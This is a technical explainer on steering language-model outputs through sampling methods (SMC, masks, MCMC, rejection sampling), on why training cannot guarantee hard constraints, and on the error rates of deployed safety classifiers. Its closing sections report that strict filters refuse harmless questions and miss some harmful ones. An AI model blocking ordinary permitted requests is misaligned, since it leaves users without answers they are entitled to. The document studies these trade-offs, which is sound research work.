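If a reward model scores only finished texts, nothing distinguishes good particles from bad ones until the end. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, therefore train a lookahead function, called a twist. When the base model proposes the tokens, a particle's weight is multiplied at each step by the ratio of the twist after the new token to the twist before it. In the two-branch example, an exact twist would give A a weight of 0.01 and B a weight of 0.9 right after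 the first token, so SMC would drop most of the A particles before writing their endings. The twist can also guide the proposal, as in guided decoding. If that twist is exact, all weights stay equal and resampling is unnecessary.

Their training method, contrastive twist learning, raises the twist on beginnings of texts from the target and lowers it on beginnings to which the current twist gives too much weight. They tested it by making a 33-million-parameter story model produce stories that a classifier rated at least 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one such story. Sampling complete stories from the base model and then weighting them generally found none. SMC with the base model as proposal and learned twists as weights sampled the target accurately, given enough particles. Using the twists in the proposal as well reduced the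 number of particles needed by orders of magnitude.

Some checks need no training but are too slow to run on every token in the vocabulary. Loula and colleagues put fast syntax checks in the mask and run the slow checks only on the particles. The table shows their results with ten particles. The first three rows are accuracies, and the last is a drug-likeness score between 0 and 1.

| Task | Model | Slow check | Base model | Mask | SMC |
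|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal of a block-stacking plan | Llama 3.1 8B | simulate a correct plan | 6.3% | 8.6% | 41.9% |
| Python for data science | Llama 3 70B | run the code on a test case | 21.3% | – | 40.7% |
| Database queries in SQL | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | match columns to tables | 53.1% | 55.9% | 62.0% |
| Drug-like molecules | Llama 3.1 8B | validate the partial molecule | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.58 |

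Some of the gains come from information that the base model lacks, rather than from better sampling. The block-stacking check uses a known correct plan, and the Python check uses a test case from the benchmark. Loula and colleagues found that correcting the mask's distortion helped less than adding the slow checks or adding resampling. Resampling also saved computation. In three of the four tasks, SMC did at least as well as weighting complete texts did with ten times as many particles.

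### Checking only a few tokens

A full mask may require more than 100,000 checks per token, which is impractical if each check runs a program. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that draws one token from the base model and checks only that one. If the token fails, the method removes it from the vocabulary for that step and draws again. The first token to pass has exactly the distribution that a full mask would give.

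SMC also needs the total probability of the allowed tokens, which the sampler no longer computes. To estimate it, the sampler continues until a second draw passes and calculates

(1 − m) / (n + 1)

where m is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first success and n is the number rejected in both searches. Suppose that after A there is one forbidden ending with probability 0.99 and one valid ending with probability 0.01. The estimate is 0.005 in 99% of cases and 0.5 or 1 in the rest, which averages to exactly 0.01. Single estimates can be far off, but an estimate that is right on average is enough for SMC to converge.

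The sampler typically checked only two or three tokens per step. On a test of matching text patterns, it was at least as accurate as a full mask and took 0.13 seconds per output instead of 6.91.

Adding SMC with five particles raised the share of valid JSON documents from 78% to 90%, and accuracy on the block-stacking task from 18% to 53%. It made no difference on molecules or text patterns, where the checker already blocked every token that had no valid continuation. On SQL, SMC reached 60.8%, but generating ten complete queries and discarding the invalid ones reached 60.0% in about half the time. SMC is therefore most useful when problems can be detected early in partial texts and valid complete texts are rare.

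### Bounding log Z from both sides

SMC can also measure how well a fine-tuned model approximates its target posterior. The identity for J implies that KL(π‖π*) equals log Z minus J(π)/β. A developer can estimate J from the policy's own texts, but needs log Z to tell whether that estimate is close to the maximum. Zhao and colleagues estimate log Z by bounding it from below and above.

Ordinary SMC runs give the lower bound. Their estimates of Z are correct on average, so by Jensen's inequality the log of the estimate is, on average, at most log Z.

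The upper bound requires a text drawn exactly from the target. Each run includes this text as one of the particles, and resampling always keeps at least one copy of it. The average estimate of log Z over such runs is at least the true value.

The reason is easiest to see with a single particle, a proposal q and no resampling. The weight of a complete text is

w(x) = π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / q(x) = Z · π*(x) / q(x)

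Averaging its logarithm over texts from q, and then over texts from the target, gives

average over q: log Z − KL(q‖π*)

average over π*: log Z + KL(π*‖q)

One average underestimates log Z by the reverse KL, and the other overestimates it by the forward KL. Zhao and colleagues prove the general case by applying the same argument to the full record of an SMC run, including every particle and resampling choice. Both bounds converge to log Z as the number of particles grows.

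For the four replies from the RLHF section at β = 1, log Z is 1.23. With the base model as proposal, log w(x) is the reward, so one particle gives a lower bound of 0.75, the average reward under the base model, and an upper bound of 1.76, the average reward under the posterior. Two particles narrow the bounds to 0.92 and 1.55.

Once log Z is known accurately, substituting the fine-tuned model for q in the two formulas gives its divergence from the target in both directions.

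Exact samples from the target are sometimes easy to obtain. Rejection sampling provides them if the base model produces acceptable texts often enough. When the task is to fill in a missing beginning, one can generate a whole text from the base model and treat its ending as given. Its beginning is then an exact sample from the target for that ending.

### How far trained models lie from their targets

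Zhao and colleagues applied these bounds to small models trained in six ways. PPO minimises reverse KL to the target, and the distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises forward KL. The other four methods train a lookahead function and use it to guide the base model token by token, without resampling. Two of these are contrastive learning and FUDGE. The third, SIXO, learns to distinguish target texts from base-model texts, and the fourth, based on soft Q-learning, makes the values before and after each token consistent.

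The first task was to generate toxic stories, and the second was to generate one-star product reviews with GPT-2 Medium. In both, the target was the base model's distribution multiplied by a classifier's probability. In the third task, the story model had to generate 15 tokens that led into a given 10-token ending. The table gives the divergences in nats, with reverse KL first and forward KL second.

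| Training | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling in |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |
| SIXO twists | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.3 / 7.4 |
| Soft Q-learning twists | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.4 / 15.0 |
| FUDGE twists | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.9 / 19.9 |

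The results on toxic stories match the variational account of training. PPO came closest to the target in reverse KL, the divergence it minimises, but contrastive learning and DPG were closer in forward KL.

The other two tasks show that the choice of divergence does not determine the outcome. DPG had a lower reverse KL than PPO on both, even though only PPO trains on that divergence. The difference is clear on infilling, but on reviews it is about the size of PPO's error margin. On infilling, DPG could learn from exact samples from the target, while PPO learned only from its own samples. The gaps on this task are also large because one network had to approximate a different posterior for each ending, and the researchers averaged over 2,000 endings.

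No method reached its posterior on any task. The variational account is correct about what PPO approximates, but a developer still has to measure how good the approximation is. This is harder for the sharp targets that a small β produces, because exact samples become rare. Zhao and colleagues had no exact samples when they raised the toxicity classifier's probability to the tenth power, so they could not compute the upper bound.

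### Revising a complete text

Markov chain Monte Carlo starts with a complete text x and proposes a changed version y. The Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts the change with probability

min( 1, π*(y) · q(x | y) / ( π*(x) · q(y | x) ) )

where q(y | x) is the probability of proposing y from x. If it rejects y, it keeps x for another step. Z cancels from the ratio.

Suppose each proposal in the two-branch example is a new text written with the mask. The chain always accepts a move from A to B, but accepts a move from B to A with probability only 0.01/0.9, or about 1 in 90. The probability of A falls from 0.90 at the start to 0.34 after ten steps and 0.093 after fifty.

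The method of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues cuts the current text at some point in each step and rewrites the rest with the mask, so every text along the way is valid. They prove that the distance to the filtered model never increases and shrinks to zero, provided the chain can sometimes rewrite the whole text. They tried cutting at a random position, cutting more often where the model was uncertain, and always rewriting the whole text.

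With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ten steps reduced an approximate measure of KL divergence by a factor of 2.1 to 5.1 compared with masking alone. Starting again every time worked best by this measure, but in the fuzzing test on SQLite, cutting where the model was uncertain worked best. After an hour, the fuzzer had run 33.7% of SQLite's code branches with this method, compared with 28.3% for masking and 29.9% for ASAp. Closeness to the filtered model therefore does not fully predict usefulness for this task. The study covered one language model and two programs.

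Without the acceptance rule, a chain may converge to the wrong distribution. In *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, Du, Amini and colleagues (2024) examined three earlier samplers that treat words as points in a continuous space and use gradients to choose changes. In general, none of the three converges to its intended distribution over text. Versions with a correct limiting distribution generally produced more fluent text and met the control requirements better.

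*Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) describes a way to revise complete texts without a Markov chain. The method draws a text from the model and builds a simpler distribution around it that treats each position as independent, which makes it feasible to condition exactly on a logical rule. It then draws valid texts from the conditioned distribution, weights them by their probability under the language model and resamples. It solved every Sudoku puzzle in the paper's test, while GPT-4o solved about 45%. But a standard Sudoku has only one solution, so the rules and the given digits already determine the answer.

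### Sampling from a sharpened base model

Markov chains can also improve answers when there is no constraint or reward model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use them to sample from a distribution proportional to π0(x)^α, with α = 4, which makes already probable texts much more probable. This distribution is also the target of KL-regularised training with log π0(x) as the reward and β = 1/(α − 1), which is 1/3 here.

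Lowering the temperature to 1/4 is different, because it sharpens each next-token distribution separately. In the weather model, "sun today" is the most probable bulletin, but "rain" is the more probable first word. Sharpening whole bulletins with α = 4 gives "sun today" a probability of 0.51. A temperature of 1/4 gives it only 0.16, because it makes "rain" even more likely as the first word, although the probability of "rain" is split between two endings.

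The algorithm, power sampling, writes a block of 192 tokens, then takes ten Metropolis–Hastings steps before adding the next block. Each step picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. Karan and Du compared power sampling with a model trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy on competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science questions (GPQA).

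| Model | Benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| | GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| | GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

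For the Qwen model, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics, the domain GRPO trained on. A third model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed a similar pattern. The Phi results are weaker evidence, because GRPO hardly improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse. Lowering the temperature also accounts for most of the improvement over the base model on mathematics and programming.

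Power sampling preserved more variety than GRPO. With repeated attempts at each MATH500 problem, it solved more problems than the GRPO model, and with many attempts it matched the base model. This supports the view that much of GRPO's first-attempt gain comes from making solutions the base model could already produce more probable. It also shows that this gain is possible without reducing the number of problems solved over many attempts.

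Power sampling generated 8.84 times as many tokens per MATH500 answer as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du point out that this is about as much computation per problem as one GRPO pass with eight samples. However, training is done once, while power sampling requires the extra computation for every answer. The multiplier grows with answer length because each step rewrites, on average, half of the text so far. At the same settings, it would be about 130 for a 10,000-token answer.

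Later methods try to reduce this computation. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty to guide the resampling, and compares its results with those of several other successors, including an SMC version. The comparison uses the same three small models but takes the competing scores from earlier papers, so small differences may reflect different set-ups.

### Cost, delay and lost variety

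Generating K particles requires about K times as many tokens as generating one text. The extra time is often smaller, because a graphics processor can extend the particles in parallel. Lew and colleagues also store the network's computations for shared beginnings, so copied particles do not repeat them. In Lipkin and colleagues' experiments, generating five particles took between 2.6 and 5 times as long as generating one masked text. In three of the four tasks that Loula and colleagues studied, SMC let a small model outperform one more than eight times its size. Using SMC may therefore still take less computation than using a larger model.

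Users may also have to wait longer for the first words, since SMC can drop a beginning that looked promising. Once all the particles descend from the same beginning, that part can no longer change and a program can display it. Delay is a more serious problem for Markov chains because each step depends on the previous one, which is why Lew and colleagues prefer SMC. Karan and Du generate text in blocks, which gives the chain a better starting point, but its steps still have to run one after another.

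Repeated resampling can leave many copies of one early particle, so that the final set contains different endings to the same beginning. This is called degeneracy. One remedy is to resample only when the weights are very unequal. Loula and colleagues measure this by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², and resample when it falls below a threshold such as a third of the number of particles. In the ten-particle example it is about 1.2, so resampling is justified. Lew and colleagues extend several copies of each particle and then choose distinct survivors, adjusting the weights to keep the estimate of Z correct on average. An application that needs several independent outputs can run SMC several times, which takes more computation.

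A poor lookahead function can make SMC discard the beginnings of good texts. The final weights use the true reward, so the method still converges to the target as long as the lookahead function never gives a viable beginning a value of zero. But convergence may take far more particles than is practical. Hand-written checks avoid errors from training, though they help only if they detect problems before the text is finished. A Markov chain that rewrites complete texts needs no lookahead function, but it may need a very large number of steps if its proposals rarely produce good texts.

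## Hard constraints: why training alone cannot guarantee them, and how rejection sampling can

Training a model to obey a rule will still leave some violations, for three separate reasons. The softmax function never gives a token zero probability, training rarely samples the violations that remain, and no efficient autoregressive model can match certain filtered models. Rejection sampling checks each finished text and generates another if the check fails, which removes every violation the checker can detect. Training is still useful because it reduces the number of attempts.

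### Fine-tuning never removes a text

Fine-tuning changes only the scores that go into the softmax, so, as Kim and colleagues point out, every text the base model could write remains possible afterwards. This applies to PPO, DPO and any other method that changes only the weights. Lowering an unlikely token's score by 2.3 divides its probability by about ten, but repeating this never makes the probability exactly zero. In practice, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to zero only when the token's score is more than 100 below the highest one, and little in ordinary training would push it that far.

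Tiny probabilities add up over long texts and many users. If a banned word has a one in 100 million chance of appearing at each token, about one in 100,000 outputs of 1,000 tokens will contain it. A service that produces ten million such outputs a day would print the word about 100 times a day.

Top-p sampling gives some tokens a probability of exactly zero, but it removes them for being improbable, so a forbidden word can still be sampled wherever the context makes it likely. A smaller β does not solve the problem either, because the target of KL-regularised training gives violations some probability at every positive β. Training also cannot aim directly at the filtered model by minimising reverse KL, because, as Dymetman notes, that divergence is infinite whenever the model being trained gives any violation a positive probability.

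### Rare violations give almost no training signal

Violations also become harder to reduce as they become rarer. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, explain that reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad text only when the model generates it. Otherwise the probability falls only indirectly, because other texts become more probable or the model generalises from similar bad texts. If one output in 100,000 breaks the rule, only about one in 200 batches of 512 outputs contains a violation. In GRPO, a group without a violation produces no update.

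The training signal would fade even without sampling noise. If a model has a single adjustable score that controls whether its output breaks the rule, and is trained by exact gradient ascent on the share of permitted outputs, its violation rate ε falls at a speed of about ε² when ε is small. One factor of ε arises because the gradient shrinks as violations become rare, and the other because a given change in the score then changes the softmax probability less. Reducing violations from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 therefore takes ten times as long as reducing them from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Real optimisers often enlarge small gradients, which helps, but they still need samples that contain violations.

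Supervised training has a similar weakness. Suppose a developer generates many texts, deletes those containing a banned word and fine-tunes on the rest. Kim and colleagues note that the remaining data contain no examples of what to avoid, so greatly reducing the word's use would probably take a huge dataset. A required word is easier to teach because every training text contains it.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, RePULSe, trains a second model to find bad outputs. Its target is proportional to

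π(x) · exp(−c · r(x))

where π is the current policy and c is a positive constant. This is the usual KL-regularised target with the sign of the reward reversed and the current policy as the prior, so it favours texts that score badly but that the policy might still write. The second model learns by a version of contrastive twist learning, from the previous section, which minimises forward KL. Zhao and colleagues chose this direction because the second model should cover many kinds of bad output instead of settling on one. At each step, the policy receives an ordinary reinforcement learning update on its own samples, and a second update lowers the probability of the bad texts that the second model has found.

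They first tested this on DistilGPT2, which had to complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens. With so few possible outputs, they could calculate the total probability of words on a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

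They then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some adversarial. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of very low-scoring outputs, at least where that rate was already low. Every method drew the same number of samples, so RePULSe made only half as many policy updates. However, outputs counted as bad only if the reward model used in training gave them low scores, so the test could not detect bad outputs that the reward model had overrated.

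RePULSe may be less useful where violations are already very rare, because the second model has little to learn from. With weaker KL penalties, which make training slower to converge, it fell well behind standard methods trained for twice as many passes through the data. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the second model is trained to be harmful, so a capable version could do damage if someone leaked or stole it. Because the policy still uses a softmax, the method makes violations rarer but does not eliminate them.

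### Filtered models that no efficient model can match

For some rules, a network could not match the filtered model even if it could output probabilities of exactly zero and had unlimited training data. Kim and colleagues prove this by adapting a result from *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021).

The proof uses a logic problem called 3SAT. A 3SAT formula combines true-or-false variables into clauses, each of which offers up to three ways to be true. An example is

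(x1 or not x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x3)

Setting x1 and x2 to true and x3 to false makes both clauses true, so this formula has a solution. Setting only x2 to true makes the first clause false. Checking a proposed solution is quick, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 possible settings. Nobody knows a method that finds a solution quickly in every case.

A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient method can solve, and NP is the class for which an efficient method can check a proposed solution. An efficient method for 3SAT would give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. The theorem assumes the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe.

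Suppose a base model writes a formula, a separator and a setting of the variables, and gives every such text positive probability, whether or not the setting is a solution. The rule is that the setting must make the formula true, which a program can check efficiently. The filtered model always writes a correct solution after the formula, so it never writes a formula that has no solution.

Suppose an efficient autoregressive model had the same distribution as this filtered model. We could then check whether a formula has a solution by feeding the formula and the separator to the model and multiplying the next-token probabilities. The product would be positive if a solution exists and zero otherwise. This would solve 3SAT efficiently, so no such model exists if P ≠ NP. To match the filtered distribution, a model must determine whether the lookahead function V is zero after the formula, before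 it writes any of the solution.

The theorem adds little for a strict softmax, which never outputs zero and so cannot match any filtered model that forbids something. It matters because the same argument covers models that can output zeros, such as a network with a token mask. Lin and colleagues show that for some distributions, including some that give every text a positive probability, no efficient autoregressive model can approximate the next-token probabilities even to within a constant factor. Their results hold for any amount of training, and even if the number of parameters grows polynomially with the length of the text. They assume that stored parameters of this size would not make NP problems easy, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

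### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that at least one combination of base model and rule is impossible to match, but not that banning a word is such a rule. Kim and colleagues say they know of no way to build an autoregressive model that exactly matches a neural network filtered for a banned word. They doubt that one exists but have no proof. Lin and colleagues leave open whether most rules that are easy to check cause this difficulty or only a few do.

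Some cases have exact solutions. If a rule fixes the opening words of a text, the model can continue from them. If the base model is an n-gram model, which predicts each token from the previous few, one can combine it exactly with an automaton that detects a banned word, because both have a finite number of states.

The theorem also concerns how difficulty grows with text length, and it gives no specific length at which a particular network must fail. For texts up to a fixed length, a large enough table could store every next-token probability of the filtered model, though the table would be far too large to build for ordinary texts.

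It also does not rule out a model that never breaks the rule. For example, a model could always write the same correct solution to a given formula, although its distribution would be very different from the filtered model's. For a banned word, a mask guarantees that the word never appears, as long as it covers every way of spelling the word in tokens. Gemma's vocabulary, for example, can produce "amazing" as one token or as "ama" followed by "zing". The remaining problem with the mask is the distortion described in the section on grammars, which is small if the base model seldom writes the word.

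Lin and colleagues describe another way around the theorem, letting the model write hidden text before the visible text. In the 3SAT example, the model could first choose values for the variables in the hidden text, then write only clauses that those values make true. It could then produce every satisfiable formula and no others. However, computing the probability of a visible text would require summing over all the hidden texts that could have led to it. Models that reason before they answer have this structure, so the theorem does not directly limit the distribution of their final answers, but their softmax still gives every violation some probability.

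### GUARD: train a proposal, then resample

Training can bring a model close to the filtered model but cannot guarantee that it follows the rule, so Kim and colleagues combine training with rejection sampling in GUARD. They first train a model, called the proposal, to approximate the filtered model. GUARD then samples complete texts from the proposal until one passes the check, and returns that text.

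Let g be the filtered model, a′ the proposal and g′ the distribution of the texts that GUARD returns. Let A be the acceptance rate, the share of the proposal's texts that obey the rule. Resampling discards the forbidden texts and rescales the others, so for every permitted text

g′(x) = a′(x) / A

This means that a′(x) = A · g′(x), which one can substitute into the forward KL from the filtered model to the proposal:

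KL(g‖a′) = Σx g(x) · log( g(x) / (A · g′(x)) ) = KL(g‖g′) − log A

The substitution is valid throughout the sum because g gives probability only to permitted texts.

Of the two terms on the right, KL(g‖g′) is the distance between GUARD's output and the ideal filtered model, and −log A is the log of the average number of attempts GUARD needs, 1/A. Neither term can be negative, so neither can exceed KL(g‖a′). Training that reduces KL(g‖a′) therefore lowers the upper limit on both the distance and the average number of attempts. For example, if KL(g‖a′) falls to 1 nat, at least 37% of attempts succeed and the output is within 1 nat of the ideal filtered model.

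In the toy weather model, a ban on "tomorrow" gives a filtered model with probabilities of 0.45 for "rain today" and 0.55 for "sun today". Suppose training produces a proposal that gives these two bulletins probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40, and the forbidden ones 0.10 in total. The acceptance rate is then 0.9, and GUARD's output has probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44. The divergence KL(g‖a′) is 0.13, of which 0.02 is distortion and 0.11 comes from rejected attempts.

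A high acceptance rate is not enough by itself. A proposal that always writes "sun today" is accepted every time, but KL(g‖g′) is infinite because "rain today" never appears. Using the base model as the proposal gives exactly the filtered model, but the whole divergence is then due to rejected samples.

This last case matters for rules that a model already follows almost all the time. If one output in 100,000 breaks the rule, plain rejection sampling needs 1.00001 attempts on average and changes the output distribution only by removing violations. Resampling therefore needs the fewest extra attempts for the rarest violations, which are the hardest to remove by training, though running the checker still takes computation. GUARD's training stage is useful for rules that the base model usually breaks.

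### A required word and a happy ending

Kim and colleagues tested GUARD on two such rules. In the first test, Gemma-2B had to write 30 tokens containing "amazing". The base model did so in 0.23% of attempts, so rejection sampling needed about 435 attempts per output. Training raised the acceptance rate to 41.6%, which reduced this to about 2.4 attempts.

They compared three ways to obtain a proposal. The first was to prompt the base model to include the word. The second was supervised fine-tuning on base-model samples that happened to contain the word, but only about 1,800 of 800,000 did. The third was the distributional policy gradient, which samples from the proposal as it improves and so finds more permitted texts as training goes on. In the best version, they first fine-tuned the model on permitted texts obtained by prompting, then applied the policy gradient without the prompt.

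Supervised fine-tuning stopped improving, but the policy gradient continued to improve. For the same number of samples, the version that began with prompted texts had a higher acceptance rate and less distortion than every supervised run. Its output was 0.63 nats from the filtered model. Prompting alone achieved a high acceptance rate, but its texts were far from the filtered model.

They also tried generating text normally and forcing "amazing" as the last token if it had not yet appeared. This always satisfies the rule, but its distribution was 6.06 nats from the filtered model's. Nearly all of the filtered model's texts contain the word before the last position, and this method produces such texts about as rarely as the base model does.

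In the second test, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on short stories received two gloomy opening sentences and had to end the story happily, with a last sentence that a classifier scored above 0.98 for positivity. The acceptance rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%, which cut the average number of attempts per accepted story from 200 to about 3.3. The methods ranked in much the same order as in the first test.

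The table compares how varied the accepted texts are. Similarity measures how close the outputs are in meaning. For both similarity and Self-BLEU-5, lower values indicate more variety.

| Accepted texts from | Required word: Self-BLEU-5 | Required word: similarity | Happy ending: Self-BLEU-5 | Happy ending: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.032 | 0.365 | 0.337 | 0.876 |
| GUARD with policy gradient | 0.040 | 0.372 | 0.344 | 0.868 |
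| GUARD with prompting | 0.156 | 0.488 | 0.554 | 0.956 |

All the texts in the table obey the rule, so the differences come entirely from the choice of proposal. The prompted model tended to put "amazing" near the beginning and wrote in general terms, while the filtered model and the trained proposal used the word throughout the text. The prompted model's stories also turned cheerful too early and too abruptly.

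In the first test, training took 800,000 samples and saved about 430 attempts per output. The savings make up for the training samples after roughly 1,900 outputs, or somewhat more if the compute for updating the weights is included. But each new rule requires a new proposal, whereas Ctrl-G requires only a new automaton. The tests also used small models and short texts, and the story test had only five openings. The acceptance rate could be much lower on other prompts.

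Kim and colleagues tried to remove the remaining distortion with a Markov chain that used the trained model as its proposal. The chain converged very slowly, and each step took at least as much computation as a full run of GUARD.

In practice, a service has to limit the number of attempts. At an acceptance rate of 41.6%, all twenty of twenty attempts fail in about one of every 47,000 requests, and the service has to return an error. Rejection sampling therefore guarantees that any text it returns has passed the check, but not that it will return one within a fixed time.

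### Rules that require two traits at once

*Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Mahesh, 2025) compared supervised training, DPO and constrained decoding on a rule designed to counter gender stereotypes. Each model had to complete a sentence such as "The nurse was" in 8 to 15 words, using at least one word for assertiveness, such as "confident", and one for warmth, such as "caring". There were ten words of each kind, giving 100 possible pairs.

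| Method | Obeyed the rule | Different word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.87% | 100 |
| DPO | about 4.5% | 24 |
| Ctrl-G | 100% | 13 |

After supervised fine-tuning, 20 of 15,000 outputs still broke the rule. At ten million outputs a day, the same rate would give about 13,000 violations daily. Only Ctrl-G, which enforces the rule during decoding, guaranteed that every output followed it.

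Mahesh's experiment does not establish his conclusion that preference learning cannot teach a rule of the form "A and B". He argues that comparisons rank outputs without specifying what an output must contain, but a reward can be high only when both traits are present, and DPO can represent any reward up to a constant for each prompt. A more likely explanation is that the DPO loss constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of two replies. If the starting model almost never combines the two traits, sentences that do can become many times more probable and still be rare. Before this training, none of the three chat models in the study combined them. The DPO runs also used a quarter of the learning rate of the supervised runs, and developers usually apply DPO after supervised training instead of in place of it.

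The variety figures also need care. Mahesh generated the supervised training data by filling 18 sentence templates with words from the two lists, so the model's even use of those words largely reflects the templates. Ctrl-G's repetitive wording may come more from beam search, which favours the most probable phrases, than from the constraint. Ctrl-G also ran on GPT-2 Large, while the other two methods trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The study is small, with 20 occupations and 750 training examples or pairs.

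### The checker's errors

GUARD guarantees only that its outputs pass the check. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it can still produce undesirable texts if the checker does not match the real requirement. The check is exact for a required word, but for a happy ending it is a classifier's prediction about one sentence.

A classifier's small error rate matters most when few texts pass the check. In the story test, 0.5% of the base model's texts passed. If the classifier wrongly passed one in 1,000 of the stories that did not end happily, those errors would make up about a fifth of the accepted stories, because filtering makes every text that passes 200 times as frequent, including those that should have failed. Even a model that matched the filtered model perfectly would reproduce these errors.

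When violations are rare, false alarms become the larger problem. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Anthropic runs on its own models to detect misuse. After each response, the same model follows a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, this check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier also makes errors, so the share of all harmful conversations that the check catches may differ from 78%.

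Suppose an output filter had the same error rates, and 100 of a service's ten million daily outputs broke the rule. The filter would miss 22 violations and reject about 100,000 permitted outputs, so fewer than one rejection in 1,000 would be correct. If these false alarms were scattered at random, they would be almost harmless, because a second sample would usually pass. But if the filter rejected nearly every answer on some legitimate topic, the service would fail on that topic however often it resampled.

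Rules about meaning are especially hard to check. A list of banned words misses an insult made of ordinary words and blocks a quotation that a historian needs. More elaborate rules can capture part of the meaning, but the guarantee covers only what the rules state. Yidou-Weng and colleagues used Meta-Ctrl to enforce physical preconditions on household plans generated by Llama 3.1 8B. Every plan could be executed, compared with 1% of the unconstrained model's plans, but only 47% completed the task.

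### Streaming and deployed filters

Many services display text while the model is still writing it. With resampling, the service must wait for the complete text before showing any, because it cannot take back words it has already shown. At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds, and the user also has to wait for any failed attempts unless the service generates several answers at once.

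A compromise is to hold back one block of text at a time and redraw only that block if it breaks the rule. This is enough for a banned word, but not for a rule about how the text ends. It also distorts the distribution, as a mask does. If every continuation of the displayed text would break the rule, the service can only stop.

Deployed safety filters usually block a suspicious answer instead of drawing another. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage system that screens both requests and outputs. A classifier that needs little compute uses the model's internal activations to check all traffic, and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate classifier. During a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, and Anthropic reports roughly 1% extra computation. The first version raised refusals of harmless queries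 by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%, which limited its deployment, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). At ten million harmless queries a day, wrongful refusals would fall from about 38,000 to 5,000.

The rate of false alarms depends on how strict the developer makes the filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that in June 2026 the stricter filters on Claude Fable 5 flagged the question "What is protein?", although the same question later received a normal answer. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers for new threats.
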